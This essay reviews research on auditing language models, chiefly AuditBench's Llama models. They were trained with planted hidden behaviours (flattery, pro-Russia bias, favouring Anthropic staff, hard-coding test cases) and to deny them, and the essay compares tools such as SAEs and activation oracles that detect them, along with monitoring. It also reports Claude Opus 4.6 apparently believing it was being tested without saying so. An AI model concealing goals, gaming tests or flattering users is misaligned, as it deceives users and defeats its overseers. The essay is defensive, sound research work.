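In 2025, Marks and colleagues similarly trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

Such an exercise is realistic, but four teams are too few to compare many tools, and people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. Other researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach from one test model to 56.

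Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. To prevent confessions, they trained every version on evasive answers and also penalised confessions directly in half of them.

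An agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's activations. It gave the model many openings of plain text, outside the usual chat format, and let it continue them. Tools that used activations helped on some models and got in the way on others. These are the average results for five such tools, including SAEs:

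| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they prevented confessions | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | evasive answers | from 40.2 to 46.9% |
| Conversations | evasive answers | almost none |
| Documents | penalties for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | penalties for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made these tools look generally useful. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind best represents future language models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Such testing shows when a result depends on how the builders planted the behaviour, though it doesn't prove that any of the 56 models is realistic.

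The plain-text tool's success shows such a dependence. It found the behaviour in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce another when asked to continue a text. The tool's gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when the researchers had also penalised confessions. A flaw that develops during ordinary training comes with no such documents, so a score above 80 per cent is little guide to how often the tool would find one.

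SAEs and similar tools may benefit in the same way. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely.

A poor result is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have caused it rather than the tool. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. SAEs found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents followed up with general coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another condition, the agents could have asked the model to continue plain text, but in two thirds of runs they never tried.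 These scores measure a tool and its user together, so a more capable agent might get better results from the same tool.

### A known behaviour with an unknown mechanism

The builders of these models know what behaviour they planted but not how the network produces it. The model that favours Russia, for example, might have developed a general preference that affects every policy discussion, or it might draw on the invented documents whenever the name "PRISM-4" appears. The researchers gave it that name in training and repeated it in the model's instructions during the audit. The two mechanisms could produce the same answers in the audit but different answers without the name.

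AuditBench can show that a tool helps people find a behaviour, which is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. It can't show that the tool has correctly explained the behaviour, because an agent that guesses "favours Russia" succeeds whether or not the explanation is right. An SAE feature for "geopolitics" might lead the agent to that guess even if the feature plays no part in producing the biased answers.

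InterpBench has an answer key for which components matter, but only in tiny models that each perform one task, while AuditBench uses a model with 70 billion parameters and many abilities but has no such key.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Tests with planted behaviours are especially important for tools that describe activations in words, because their output can sound convincing whether or not it is true. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model plays a game in which it must help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle identifies both the word and the goal of the game from the activations.

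The researchers planted the word, so they can mark the oracle's answer right or wrong. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with such tests, called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text alone. Suppose the model has just written "It has a trunk and leaves". Anyone who read this sentence could guess "tree" without seeing the activations, so the oracle's correct answer would not be evidence that it had found a secret.

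The usual training may encourage this, because part of it rewards an oracle for predicting the text before or after the activations it receives. A simple control is to give another language model the same text without the activations and ask it the same question. Only the oracle's advantage over that model would be evidence that it extracts something the text doesn't reveal.

On AuditBench, activation oracles were among the better tools that use activations, and beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. They did especially well on one of the models trained on documents and evasive answers, which opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs, 14 with an oracle, and 15 with each of two tools that don't use activations. None of the tools that use activations helped with the model that praises Anthropic's staff.

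In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then try to rebuild it from the description. They gave the autoencoders to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This matters because a developer who finds a flaw that nobody planted may have no small set of documents that explains it.

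The team also used the autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody had planted this belief, so the researchers had no known answer to check the descriptions against and looked for support from independent methods. Agreement between methods is good evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it is weaker if they all detect, for example, that the text resembles a typical test, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

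By late 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to help with safety within 18 months, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic also increasingly needs to find out why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time.

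A monitor needs a low rate of false alarms, and AuditBench doesn't measure this. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is misaligned, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million responses, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. To estimate the number of false alarms, researchers would also need to test the monitor on models without the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Llama had quirks of its own before they changed it, so even then an apparent false alarm may be a real problem that nobody planted.
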